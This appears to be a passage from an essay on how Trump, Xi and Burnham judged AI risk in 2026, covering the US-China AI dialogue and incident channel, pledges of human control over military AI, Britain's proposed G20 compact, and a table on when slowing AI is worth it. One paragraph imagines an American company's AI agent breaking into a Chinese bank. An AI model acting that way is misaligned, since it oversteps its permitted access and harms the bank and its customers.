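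On 24 September the two presidents talked in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes. Xi wanted continued dialogue, joint efforts to prevent misuse of AI, and a promise that it would stay under human control. He also said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". That was probably a complaint about American limits on chip sales, which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) identifies as a Chinese grievance.

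Trump had written that morning that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Xi's remarks at the White House did not match that claim. But neither man publicly proposed a binding limit on what companies could build, so Trump was partly right that they disagreed little in practice.

The United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". China's State Council announced the same agreement but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both texts.

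The difference over the name is harmless, but a similar difference over the word "incident" would not be, and the White House did not define that word. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese bank. U.S. officials might not know for days. They could then classify the event as a crime, a software fault or an SI incident, and only the last would require them to call Beijing. If Chinese officials discovered the intrusion before hearing from Washington, they might reasonably suspect an attack.

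Relying on communication channels alone is risky. When US forces went on alert one night in October 1973, Kissinger and his colleagues had a working line to Moscow but never used it to mention the alert.

Still, the channel was a sensible first step. It required little effort or trust from either country, and it could prevent the kind of mistake people feared most after 1962. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax. Either Trump thought serious AI incidents were possible, or he let Bessent prepare for incidents he did not expect.

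Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit on the agreement, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. This position is at least consistent, because a government can want a hotline with its rival and still refuse to let an international body regulate its companies.

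### What happened to the November exchange

Six weeks later, on 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had said the dialogue now existed and the two countries were establishing the warning channel, but he did not say that it was working.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, for about an hour. They spoke through interpreters and also had trade, farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz to discuss, so they cannot have spent long on AI. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it.

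The meeting produced two statements about AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

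The second promise could be the more important. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new promise would extend this to other uses of force. But Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of "major" operations. Drones and missile defences make many small decisions faster than people can follow, so the two versions would have very different effects. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe a commander who studies the options or one who presses a button whenever the software recommends it.

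China's foreign ministry said that Xi had called for coordination to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) observes that the ministry's account did not describe any specific mechanism the leaders had agreed on. Because the United States announced the agreement on television and China did not spell it out, it would be easy to deny later.

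Trump opened the meeting by telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This applies the "smart president" claim to diplomacy. Good personal relations help. Reagan and Gorbachev got further because each came to believe the other was sincere. But an arrangement that depends on two men aged 80 and 73 cannot reassure anyone about 2030, so it does not solve the commitment problem.

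Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump's supporters would say that the limits give him something to trade, and that restricting China's computing power also slows the race. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own. If that effort succeeds, the limits will lose their value in negotiations, which is a reason to trade them sooner.

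### Was there a better deal?

Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they also value AI for global competition. Other analysts in the same article expected only modest steps. Two agreements and a vague promise in two months are a fair result by that standard.

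Trump may have missed an opportunity in September. Two leading American companies were already slowing down, and his government had given up nothing to bring this about. He could have presented the slowdown to Xi as an American concession and asked what Chinese companies would do in return. In public, he instead said that the warnings were exaggerated. It is not known whether he raised the idea in private.

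Asking Xi would have tested whether he meant anything specific by "human control", just as Reykjavik showed each leader what the other might give up. One could object that the United States could not have checked whether Chinese companies had slowed down, and that boasting of an American slowdown might have encouraged them to hurry, but Trump did not have to accept a bad answer.

Xi could have done more too. He repeatedly asked for cooperation but, as far as the public accounts show, never made a concrete offer, such as letting foreign experts test a Chinese model. He and Trump will have other chances, including at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in eight months. Few American and Soviet leaders had so many opportunities to correct a misunderstanding.

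### Xi's words and China's conduct

Xi has been the more consistent of the two. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that countries should share rules and technical standards for AI. In September and November he said that people must keep control of it. In between, his government called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

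His supporters can say that he took the danger seriously while Trump was calling it a hoax, and that he kept talking to Washington despite the chip controls. Critics can reply that his statements required him to give up nothing, since shared rules would mostly restrain the United States, which is ahead. They can add that a party that wants to control everything else can easily promise "human control" of AI.

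China's conduct, which is a better test than speeches, suggests that Xi wants AI progress to be faster as well as safer. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that he boasted to business leaders on 18 November about the large number of Chinese AI models. China's rules for public AI services still don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A leader who put human control first would probably close that gap, and Xi could do so without American consent.

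Bessent has also accused China of producing "dangerous" models that attackers use. He had an interest in saying so, because he was arguing that American companies must keep their lead. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says cooperation is difficult because each country sees the other as the problem.

Xi's use of advice is the hardest for outsiders to judge. American officials quarrel in public, as Bessent did when he aired his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. Any such arguments in China stay secret, so Xi may be hearing excellent advice, or his officials may be telling him that all is well.

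### Burnham's compact

On 30 November Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, he warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

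Burnham described the danger more specifically than Trump or Xi did, naming a mechanism that disclosure and independent checks would help governments notice. The plan also gives a role to other countries, which have no say in talks between Washington and Beijing but would suffer equally from a catastrophe.

His bargaining position is weak. The G20 works by consensus, the United States has already asked it to stay out of AI governance, and Britain has little to offer Trump to change his mind. The United States also refused to sign the closing declaration of the AI summit that President Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025. Britain, under an earlier prime minister, refused too, partly because it found the text too vague about how countries would govern AI. A compact that every G20 member could sign might be even vaguer.

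Burnham can act on AI at home without other countries' agreement, but he has chosen to wait for it. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee called for in September. A British law would have limited reach because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. It might also make the compact harder to negotiate if other countries disliked it. But if Britain already required disclosure from companies operating there, it could show other countries how the rule works. Waiting also gives any G20 member that blocks the compact some influence over British law.

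The other leaders of nuclear-armed states have done much less about advanced AI. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, but Trump had named nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine as the subjects he wanted to raise there.

### The record against the parts of judgement

| | Trump | Xi | Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp of the risk | Has called fears of it a hoax and the risk itself manageable | Says humans must keep control but not how | Warns specifically of AI that improves itself |
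| Use of advice | Hears open disagreement, some of it from people with money at stake | Almost entirely hidden | Will chair a committee of ministers |
| Consistency | Steady aims, shifting statements about danger | Steady statements, with a gap in domestic rules | Too new to judge |
| Deals | A dialogue, a channel and undefined guardrails | The same | A proposal that nobody has yet signed |

One of Trump's sources of advice on AI was Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI and would lose business in a slowdown. On 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage rejecting predictions of doom, and told the audience over the speaker that the whole thing was a hoax. Huang knew far more about AI than most politicians did, and a sensible president would want his opinion. Amodei and Altman also had money at stake, but their warnings went against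 their short-term interests, which is usually a reason to give advice extra weight when experts disagree.

One could doubt their motives too. Rules may protect large companies from smaller rivals, and a company that is already slowing down gains if its competitors must slow down too. A president could reasonably discount both groups' views and ask people who have no stake. It is not publicly known whether Trump did so.

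### Mistaken judgement or different values

A leader who refuses to slow AI down may be judging badly, or may hold different beliefs or want different things. For example, suppose that slowing down would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but make China 20 percentage points more likely to take the lead, and that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as China taking the lead. Slowing down is then the better choice if the risk of catastrophe without a slowdown is above 4%.

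| Leader's estimate of the risk | Catastrophe is 10 times as bad as falling behind | Catastrophe is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Press on | Press on |
| 1% | Press on | Slow down |
| 10% | Slow down | Slow down |

Two leaders in the first column of choices could disagree only about the size of the risk, while two in the middle row agree about the risk but disagree about how bad extinction is compared with Chinese dominance. None of them has reasoned badly. A critic who accepts the Anthropic researcher's 10% will think a leader who presses on is reckless, but that leader may be following the same logic from an estimate of 1%.

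Some errors of judgement are faults whatever a leader's values. One is claiming more certainty than the evidence supports. Informed people put the risk from AI anywhere from almost nothing to 10% or more, so no leader can know that it is a hoax. Another is refusing to investigate. The best choice at a 1% risk differs from the best choice at 10%, so both cautious and competitive leaders should want incident reports and independent tests of new models, which are much less burdensome than a pause. Trump's record on investigating the risk is mixed. He set up a review and agreed to an incident channel, but he made the review voluntary and told the public that there was little to discover.

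Leaders are also at fault when their methods defeat their own goals, whatever those goals are. An American president who wants the country to lead in AI should worry about an accident at an American company, because an accident could set the country back further than a short delay would. A Chinese leader who wants cooperation should make at least one offer that his rival can check.

A leader's sincerity is hardest to judge when his stated beliefs match his interests. The United States opposes shared rules while it is ahead, and China supports them while it is behind. Trump and Xi could both be sincere, but they would probably say much the same if they weren't. A decision that went against a leader's interests would be better evidence of what he believes. Examples would be Trump delaying an American model that was ahead of its Chinese rivals, or Xi admitting foreign inspectors to a Chinese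 laboratory.

### Why one year cannot settle it

We can learn almost nothing about these leaders from the absence of a catastrophe in 2026. If a careless AI policy carried a 2% risk of catastrophe each year and a careful one 0.2%, the chance of eleven months without a catastrophe would be 98.2% under the careless policy and 99.8% under the careful one. After those eleven months, someone who started out 50% confident that the policy was careful should be only 50.4% confident.

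Some of the decisions have not had time to produce results. No known emergency has yet tested the incident channel, nobody has written down the minimum guardrails, and the compact is a few days old. Even the June directive is hard to assess, because its benefit, if any, would be an attack or theft that did not happen.

Private records could also change this assessment of today's leaders, as the discovery of Kennedy's secret trade changed assessments of him. Trump may have made Xi an offer that neither has disclosed, or Xi may have refused one.

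A serious accident at an American or Chinese laboratory would be a much better test. That country's government would have to decide within hours whether to use the new channel to tell its main rival what had gone wrong, even though staying silent might keep the accident hidden.
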